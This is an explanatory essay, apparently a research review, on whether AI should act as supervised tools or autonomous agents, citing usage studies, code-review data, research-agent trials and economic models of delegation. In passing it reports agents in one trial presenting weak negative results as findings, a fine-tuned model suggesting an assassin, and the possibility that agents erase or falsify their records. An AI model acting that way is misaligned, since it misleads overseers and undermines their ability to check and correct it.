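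Users may get better results when they stay involved in a task. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded at about 60 percent of API tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45 percent of those that would take more than five hours. The API success rate fell to 50 percent for tasks of around 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimated that the rate in chat would fall that far only for tasks of around 19 hours, and attributed the difference to users' corrections. But Claude judged its own success, and chat users can choose suitable tasks or break up difficult ones, so corrections may explain only part of the difference.

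### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

The June report also rates how much of the decision-making users leave to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of that difference to users leaving more decisions to Claude on the same tasks, and the rest to a different mix of outputs. In the clearest example, producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, compared with a median of one human prompt in Claude Code.

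One prompt doesn't necessarily mean the user paid less attention, since they might have written long instructions at the start or edited the finished file without telling Claude. People who write blog posts in a programming tool are probably also unusual. Still, users clearly don't settle on one level of delegation for each kind of task.

The report also suggests that people stay involved in valuable work. In chat and Cowork conversations about work from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those about work from the lowest-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns.

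### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks more closely at supervision in Claude Code, at a time when the program asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

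Both figures can rise because approvals and interruptions are partly substitutes. A user who approves every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so she seldom has to stop Claude mid-task, while a user who has turned approvals off can only watch and step in. In at least some of their sessions, experienced users have in effect moved from being "in the loop" (approving each action) to "on the loop" (watching and stepping in when needed).

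This change probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, and turns were spread evenly across sessions, people would have to interrupt about 1 percent of turns when approving actions and 21 percent when not approving them. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

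Interruptions don't directly measure safety. Users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. The study doesn't show how often people missed an action they should have stopped.

In API use, human involvement fell as tasks became more complex. Claude detected it in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving each step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results fairly easily, so users may be slower to give up approvals in law or medicine.

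Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These results are encouraging, but better models could explain both, and they don't show that customers supervise too much. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. Anthropic's advice against rules that require a person to approve every action also calls for caution, since such rules would make its agents harder to sell.

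People who receive many harmless requests may start approving them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93 percent approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests. That rate is consistent with approval fatigue, but users who read every request carefully could produce the same rate if 93 percent of the requests were harmless. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and measure how often people approve them.

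More reliable software could make the problem worse. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia warns that employees learn after months of dependable results that checking rarely changes anything, but that their employer still expects them to step in when the system fails.

### Agents waiting for people

Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says that two Anthropic economists, an MIT professor and a data scientist at the software company Atlassian wrote it. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, and Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives a ratio of 19 to one for research teams.

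These ratios are easy to overstate. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the study assumes each person works a 40-hour week and adds up the running time of all agents, including helper agents started by other agents. Ten helpers running for an hour count as ten hours, however little they produce.

The agents also spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for people. Without that waiting, each session could finish up to five times faster. But a waiting agent uses few resources, and employees can easily start more agents than they can attend to. Someone who runs five agents and answers each in turn might keep all of them waiting most of the time while working at full speed herself. The 80 percent figure therefore shows that attention is scarcer than agents, which gives some support to Gwern's claim that people become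 the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the company would produce five times as much without supervision.

In non-technical departments, reading everything the agents wrote would take an employee more than half the week. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

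Output per person still rose, but the increase varied widely by job. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Financial Express reports, code changes per engineer rose about 5.1 times, contracts per legal employee 3.1 times, and invoices per accounts payable employee 1.4 times. The small increase in invoices may not be due to limited attention, because an accounts office can't process more invoices than suppliers send. The study also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply. But the engineers chose whether to adopt, and those with ambitious projects had more reason to do so, so the agents may not explain the whole increase.

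For a report published in November 2026, Anthropic's economists then interviewed people at 58 customer companies about roughly 300 uses of AI. Inc. Russia reports that the most common difficulty was the volume of output people had to check, which came up 49 times. Staff resistance came up 43 times, the need for expert checks and testing 42 times, and regulation only 4 times.

Despite these complaints, checking seldom cancelled the benefit. In 55 percent of uses, companies did more or better work, and in 19 percent they saw no clear benefit. Checking used up the time saved in 5 percent of uses, and other steps in the work limited the result in another 6 percent. The true failure rate is probably higher. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* notes that the sample left out companies that had tried Claude and given up, and the estimates come mainly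 from interviews.

Staff and managers sometimes disagreed about how much checking was necessary. At one company, employees still spent more than ten minutes on some applications, although two minutes were supposedly enough after automation. Inc. Russia links this to fear of dismissal but doesn't report whether the extra time caught any mistakes. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that expert reviewers at another company resisted an automated approval process, and that managers considered offering them gift cards to comply.

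### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

The best independent evidence comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

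Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that increase was company-wide, including among people who didn't use AI. After allowing for this trend, He and colleagues estimate that AI adoption raised a developer's output by about 46 percent at the level of use reached by then. They caution that developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. They also cite a finding that 16,223 engineers at Microsoft (another seller of AI tools) produced about 40 percent more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest AI use.

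Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many as before.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review that included a written comment by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

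The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The total amount of careful review grew because there were more reviewers, but it had to cover three times as much code. Approval became less informative as the workload grew, although none of the reported changes amounts to a decision to remove people from the process.

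Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers reversed didn't rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. Automated reviewers may have replaced the missing human attention, or much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary. But He and colleagues stress that these measures miss some defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, so it's too early to conclude that quality didn't fall.

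Open-source projects show a similar tendency, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific users caused it. Among the heavily automated contributors whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so these contributors already worked with less review than others.

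*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review, and that those from developers with little responsibility for the code received less scrutiny than those from core members. AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds than human-written code. A firm that compares an agent with a programmer only by the cost of producing code will therefore underestimate the agent's cost, unless it has stopped reviewing the code.

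### What the extra code was worth

The extra pull requests at the software company seem to have contained real work. He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. They also found that working more days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and that new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. But none of these checks measures what the added code was worth to the company or its customers.

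McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found a similar gap across industries. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of survey respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating earnings stayed at 37 percent. The gains within that 37 percent may have grown, and more gains may appear later. But many large companies are expanding their use of agents before they can show a profit from them, so adoption alone is poor evidence that agents are more productive than supervised tools.

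## Does scientific research need agents?

Research matters more to this dispute than office tasks such as handling unpaid invoices. In RAND's model, agents add most to growth once they make up most of the research workforce, so a country that used AI only as a tool would lose a lot of growth if science needed agents.

This question is easier to ask about each part of an investigation than about research as a whole. Suppose a hospital laboratory finds bacteria that survive an antibiotic. Somebody has to choose a question (why do they survive?), form hypotheses (the bacteria pump the drug out or break it down), design an experiment that could distinguish between them, run it, and interpret the result.

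A tool can help with four of these parts. It can list open questions and estimate which matter most. A scientist still has to choose the question, but she does this perhaps once every few months, so waiting for her causes little delay. The tool can also write hypotheses, experimental designs and interpretations for a person to use.

Running the experiment is different because someone or something has to act. In a laboratory, that could be a technician or a robot following a fixed protocol. When the experiment is a computer program, an agent can run it, and agents have become good at this. The benchmark CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results by rerunning the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

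### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks that science can do without agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" with two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both work with probabilities, so the system can hold several competing theories at once. It has no goals in the world and keeps no memory between queries. (Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail that checks the actions of agents.)

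In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose, an AI system assigns probabilities to theories that fit the existing data, then suggests experiments that could distinguish between those theories. People run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats. Since most investigations stay within one branch of science, Bengio and colleagues expect that narrow systems might be enough for now.

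They claim that a Scientist AI would be competitive as well as safe. They say it could dramatically accelerate research, and that it could predict as well as a single large network trained end-to-end, or better, because it would break theories down into simple causes that still hold in new conditions. Sutton's bitter lesson is a weaker objection to this design than to hand-built systems, since the Scientist AI would learn the causes itself.

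But the proposal is a research plan, with no working system to compare with an agent. Bengio and colleagues would eventually train the Scientist AI from scratch, because a language model trained to imitate people might also have acquired human-like agency. They would therefore lose the benefit of much of the pre-training that other developers have already paid for. Of Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness, the design looks weakest on date, meaning how soon it could be ready compared with its rivals.

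### Ranking experiments without running them

The Scientist AI would favour experiments that are likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. Statisticians call the average reduction expected information gain:

EIG(e) = H(T) − Σ p(y | e) × H(T | y, e)

Here e is an experiment, T is the set of theories, and the sum runs over every possible result y. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

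H(T) = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit, and a theory that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Suppose the hospital laboratory considers its two explanations equally likely and can run any of three tests. The probabilities are invented.

| Test | Bacteria die if they pump the drug out | Bacteria die if they break it down | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
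| Block the pumps | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Raise the temperature | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| Raise the dose a hundredfold | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

If the laboratory blocks the pumps and the bacteria die, the probability of the pump theory rises from 50 to 90 percent. If they survive, it falls to 10 percent. Either result reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits of information. The hundredfold dose would have the most dramatic effect, but the laboratory would learn nothing from it because both theories predict that effect.

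The calculation uses only what each theory predicts, so a tool can produce the whole ranking of experiments before anyone runs one. In practice, there are far too many possible experiments to list. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a generator that proposes an experiment more often the more informative it is likely to be. To help train it, the system would pick a candidate experiment and a theory, then predict the result if the theory were true, which also requires no real experiments.

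The figures in the table could be badly misleading if the list of theories omits the correct one, for example that the bacteria survive because a mutation changed the part of the cell that the drug attacks. Bengio and colleagues accept that no system can consider every valid theory, and suggest including at least all those that scientists have already proposed. The formula also scores one experiment at a time, so it assigns no value to calibrating an instrument, which doesn't help decide between theories by itself but makes later tests more informative. A tool could rank whole sequences of experiments instead, but this would need more computing power.

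### A person between the steps

Gwern's argument that people slow down fast software also applies to research, because a long investigation can involve thousands of small choices. Suppose a project needs 2,000 choices in a row and a scientist spends three minutes on each, for a total of 100 hours. If each choice leads to a ten-second simulation, the simulations take less than six hours in total, and removing her would make the project about 19 times faster. If each choice leads to a week-long experiment instead, her three minutes per choice add only about 0.03 percent to the project's length.

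Even when the simulations are fast, the scientist doesn't have to approve every one. She could approve a batch of 200, or let the software run any simulation it likes within a fixed budget. The second arrangement is a bounded system, and it removes most of the delay without letting the software do anything outside the simulator.

### AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve

AlphaFold is the best precedent for tools in science. DeepMind built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Determining one shape by experiment could take months or years. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold's second version came close to experimental accuracy for many proteins, and DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million. Two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold did not choose research questions or run experiments. However, it had unusual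 advantages, including decades of structures determined by experiment to learn from and a precise definition of a right answer.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, has more autonomy. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic scorer tests each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs.

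People chose AlphaEvolve's problems and wrote its scorers, but they didn't approve each step. Approval would have added nothing, because the scorer was faster and more accurate than a person. AlphaEvolve is also a bounded system, because it can only write programs and have them scored, and a bad proposal wastes only a little computing power. The method works only for problems where someone can write a scorer.

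### Agents with an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each question was given to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computing hardware, and access to the web. Because nobody can write a program that scores the quality of a research paper, the papers' original authors graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

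The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own. They then tested their ideas on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented negative results as findings, even though the tests were too weak to support them. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The agents also had AI reviewers check their drafts over dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

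The agents therefore succeeded at running experiments, which a tool can't do, and did fairly well at forming hypotheses, which a tool can do. They failed at a few judgements, such as whether a dataset was good enough and when to start again. A scientist could probably have made these in a few hours spread over the six days. If so, a little supervision would have helped a lot, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that.

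The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold gave a similar result. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result is weaker evidence about AI capabilities in late 2026 than in mid-2026.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematical results look much more favourable to AI that works alone. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Most came from a single fixed procedure that used about as much computing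 power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

On that description, the model was closer to a tool than an agent. OpenAI posed the problems, the model returned proofs, and OpenAI decided which to publish. The company didn't release its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much other software was involved. But a system can evidently do a lot of mathematics by itself without taking any action in the world.

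It is still uncertain how much of the mathematics is correct. OpenAI released versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. However, a company representative said about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

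Even with Lean, people still have to assess a proof's assumptions and decide whether it matters. Some of the manuscripts make this difficult. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI reported that when one of its models disproved a conjecture about distances between points earlier that year, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Doing the same for hundreds of results at once would probably be much harder.

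### The disputed enzyme

Anthropic used agents in the biological search it announced in September 2026. Its scientists told Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, somewhat like the pattern in the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing.

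A scientist spending three minutes on each of the 3,500 candidates would have needed 175 hours just to look at them. Anthropic says such an analysis usually takes weeks to months. The agents' speed helps much less with the next stage, because people will have to find out in the laboratory what the system does.

Anthropic's claim to the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had studied the same system for four years and made the key finding more than a year earlier. The group had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on what they shared. Anthropic denies training Claude on user transcripts and says it knew of no earlier publication, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its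 own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

If Mestre's dates are right, scientists who used Claude as an assistant reached the result before the agents did. The agents would still have been very fast, unless his group's data had helped them.

### Who leads research at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index to measure how much of its own AI research Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large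 parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 25-fold rise in six months, working from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The index also measures only who does the work, not whether the 26 percent went better than it would have under closer supervision.

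METR, the nonprofit behind the programming trials, looked at results instead. It studied Anthropic from August to October and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use. Staff said this came mainly from AI assistance and much less from fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

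This is the best evidence so far that research can speed up a great deal while people remain in charge. Anthropic's staff also direct agents, so it isn't evidence for tools in the strict sense. Outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report, and METR says most of the evidence it found most useful is missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details might help others go faster.

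### Fast checks and slow experiments

The value of autonomy differs between fields mainly because some results are much quicker to check than others. Software can automatically test whether an algorithm is faster or a Lean proof is correct, so having a person approve every attempt would take up most of the time. Autonomy has a large advantage in this kind of work, but a bounded system can provide nearly all of that advantage. Machine-learning research is a mixed case because software can check whether the code runs but not whether the experiment answers the question.

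In biology, agents can shorten the search for a lead much more than the work that follows. If a search takes four weeks by hand and the laboratory work takes a year, cutting the search to one day shortens the whole project by about 7 percent. Agents save even less time in clinical trials. When a trial follows patients for two years, an agent that chooses the next step in a second instead of a day saves almost no time, while a tool that picks a more informative trial could save the two years.

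## What the economics of delegation predicts

Employers had to choose between taking advice and delegating decisions long before AI existed, and economists have a theory of when each works better. The theory concerns a principal, who wants something done, and a better-informed subordinate or expert whose interests differ somewhat from hers. Economists call the subordinate or expert the agent. They use the word more broadly than AI researchers do, so it would include a tool that only gives advice.

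### Who really decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, and the directors over its executives, but the executives often approve what the divisions propose. A principal can always overrule her subordinate, but she seldom will if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

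In their model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises with her effort, and the subordinate succeeds with probability e. Her preferred project is worth B to her, and his preferred project is worth αB to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Some projects are so bad that neither party would choose a project without knowing more about it.

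If the principal keeps formal authority, her payoff is

U = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

With probability E she knows which project is best for her and chooses it. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal if he has one, which is worth αB. The last term is the cost of her own investigation. If she delegates, her payoff is

U = e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B − g(E)

An informed subordinate now chooses his own favourite even when she knows better, and she gets hers only when he has found nothing.

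Suppose the wholesaler's software proposes how to settle disputes with suppliers, with B at €100, α at 0.8 and e at 0.9. If the clerk fully investigates half the disputes herself, the firm gains an average of €86 per dispute when she has formal authority and €77 when the software has it, before counting her time. If she is overloaded and can fully investigate only one in ten, the averages fall to €74.80 and €73, so her right to decide is worth €1.80 per dispute. The share of disputes in which she has to rely on the software's proposal rises from 45 to 81 percent, so the software gains real authority without any change in the rules.

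If both sides' effort stays the same, the principal never does worse by keeping formal authority. Delegation helps the principal in this model because a subordinate works harder when nobody can overrule him, or because he values the freedom and accepts lower wages. Neither reason applies easily to software, which presumably doesn't search less thoroughly on a fixed computing budget because a clerk might reject its proposal, and which doesn't need an incentive to take the job. The remaining argument for giving up formal authority is Gwern's complaint that approvals take the clerk's time and keep the software waiting. Aghion and Tirole's model leaves this out, because its uninformed principal approves proposals instantly and without effort.

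Aghion and Tirole also find that it can be best to give a manager more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because subordinates show more initiative when their manager is too busy to interfere. This benefit probably disappears with AI agents. If so, a firm should stop adding agents once the next one would earn less than the value of the attention it takes up.

They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate starts work without approval. The principal can stop him later at some cost, and does so only if she discovers that the loss from letting him continue is large. This is close to having a human on the loop, and it suits actions that are easy to undo. For example, the right to stop a payment after it is made is worthless if the firm can't recover the money.

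Recent work applies the distinction to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on every decision. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only when a person can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and genuinely refuse. It adds that explanations and confidence scores haven't reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

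### Deciding alone, taking advice or delegating

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal does better by delegating to an expert than by asking the expert for advice, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

The simplest version has one unknown number. Suppose the wholesaler owes a supplier compensation, and the right sum is equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €10,000. The software knows the sum, but its training has biased it toward paying too much. In units of €10,000, the sum lies between 0 and 1. The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

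If the clerk decides without any information, her best choice is to pay half, and her average loss is the variance of the unknown, 1/12, or about 0.083. If the software decides, it overpays by its bias b every time, so the loss is b². With a bias of 0.1 (€1,000), the loss is 0.01 and the clerk should delegate. With a bias of 0.3, the loss is 0.09 and she should keep control. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.29.

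A tool would give the clerk advice instead. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from an MIT course on game theory, sets out the standard theory of such advice, which Crawford and Sobel published in 1982. The theory covers "cheap talk", messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. If the clerk believed every figure, software with a bias of €1,000 would get its target payment by reporting €1,000 too much. Once she learned to subtract €1,000, the software would get closer to that target by adding more, and precise figures would stop being credible.

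With a bias of 0.1, the software can still give coarse advice, credibly reporting only whether the right sum is below or above €3,000. The clerk then pays €1,500 or €6,500, the middle of each range. When the right sum is exactly €3,000, the software favours paying €4,000, which is halfway between those two payments, so it gains nothing by misreporting. The average loss is about 0.031, much lower than the loss from deciding without advice but three times the loss from delegation. Once the bias reaches 0.25, advice conveys no information.

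The clerk can also let the software decide up to a ceiling. In this example, the best ceiling is €10,000 minus the bias. The table gives the average loss under each arrangement.

| Bias | Clerk decides alone | Clerk takes advice | Software decides | Software decides up to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

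The capped agent, a bounded system, does best in every row, and it's still worth using at a bias of 0.3, where an unrestricted agent isn't. The exact figures depend on the uniform distribution and squared losses. But a ceiling does little harm here because it takes effect only when the software would otherwise pay a large sum, which is when it is most likely to be overpaying.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This result counts against systems that ask a person to approve each action, and the result on cheap talk counts against tools.

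Both results assume that the expert anticipates the principal's response and adjusts to it. If the software reports figures that are €1,000 too high and doesn't adapt, a clerk who knows this can subtract €1,000 and lose nothing, which beats every option in the table. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is meant to be this kind of adviser, with no goals that would give it a reason to distort its answers. The clerk can also look up the delivery record, but the theory of cheap talk excludes evidence that the listener can check. So the theory's case against tools is strong only when the adviser acts strategically and its claims can't be checked.

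Experts may also learn different things when they advise than when they decide. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016) models an expert who chooses what to investigate. An expert with the power to decide learns only what serves his own interests, while one who has to convince a decision-maker also learns what matters to her. In such cases advice can be better than delegation.

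### Economic models of delegation to AI

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey what changes when AI agents replace human subordinates. Some of the changes favour delegation. Most people dislike work, so employers have to monitor them, whereas developers can in principle design AI agents that don't shirk. A firm might also choose its agent's preferences to suit the job. In bargaining, for example, a firm can benefit from using an agent that is less desperate to reach agreement than the firm itself. But if both sides do this, they may fail to make a deal that would have benefited them both.

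Hadfield and Koh also cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which the AI decided alone whenever it was confident enough and left the rest to people. This selective delegation was close to optimal. The wholesaler could sort clear bills from doubtful ones the same way, if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that a principal needs near-perfect alignment to be willing to delegate any decision at all to an AI system. Delegating a particular set of decisions requires much less alignment, and a capable system with somewhat different values can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned but less capable one. This supports delegating narrow jobs much more than it supports general autonomy.

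People may also delegate too much because they underestimate the bias. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models users who overestimate how close an AI system's preferences are to their own. In the compensation example, a clerk who thought the bias was half its true size would delegate up to a bias of 0.58 instead of 0.29. At a bias of 0.58, the loss from delegating is four times the loss from deciding blind.

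### Where software differs from an employee

The standard models usually assume that the principal knows the size of the bias. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), for instance, allows for a principal who doesn't know what circumstances the expert will face, but still assumes that she knows his preferences. With AI, the preferences are probably harder to know than the circumstances. Hadfield and Koh compare training to writing an incomplete contract, because developers can't specify the right reward for every situation, and they conclude that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimizing. They mention a language model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code, and that also suggested hiring an assassin to a user with marital troubles. Measuring that model's bias on invoices would have revealed little about its bias on other tasks.

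Uncertainty about the bias makes delegation less attractive even if the average bias stays the same. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the software has no bias and a 10 percent chance that it overpays by the full €10,000. The average bias is still 0.1, but the expected loss rises from 0.01 to 0.1, so the clerk should keep control. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) shows that a principal who knows only the largest possible upward bias, and wants to minimize her worst-case loss, should set her rules as if the bias were that large. In the compensation example, a firm that knew only that the bias was at most 0.3 would set the ceiling at €7,000. If the true bias were 0.1, the firm's loss would be 0.015, compared with 0.009 under the ideal ceiling. That difference of 0.006 is small compared with the loss from deciding without the software's information.

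Copies of a model also share their faults, and Hadfield and Koh warn that their errors may not cancel out. If 500 clerks each make an independent error of €100, equally likely to be too high or too low, the total is typically off by about €2,200. If 500 copies all err by €100 in the same direction, the total is off by €50,000. Hadfield and Koh note that automated trading probably worsened the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. One advantage of copies is that a firm can test one thousands of times and learn something about all of them, which it can't do with a new employee.

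Employers normally reduce a subordinate's bias through pay, reputation and the threat of dismissal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a large enough bonus makes the subordinate always recommend what the principal wants. A bonus doesn't motivate software, and the nearest equivalent is reward during training. But the developer usually sets that reward, long before the wholesaler gives the software any work.

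Reputation depends on a record of past behaviour. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting an AI system's authority as evidence about it accumulates. This is sensible if the system's future work resembles its past work, but a new version of the model may behave differently under the same name. Hadfield and Koh write that AI agents might also be able to erase or falsify their records. Dismissing a dishonest employee gets the attention of the others, but shutting down one copy of a model has no such effect on the other copies. Lost customers and liability for damage can still influence the developer.

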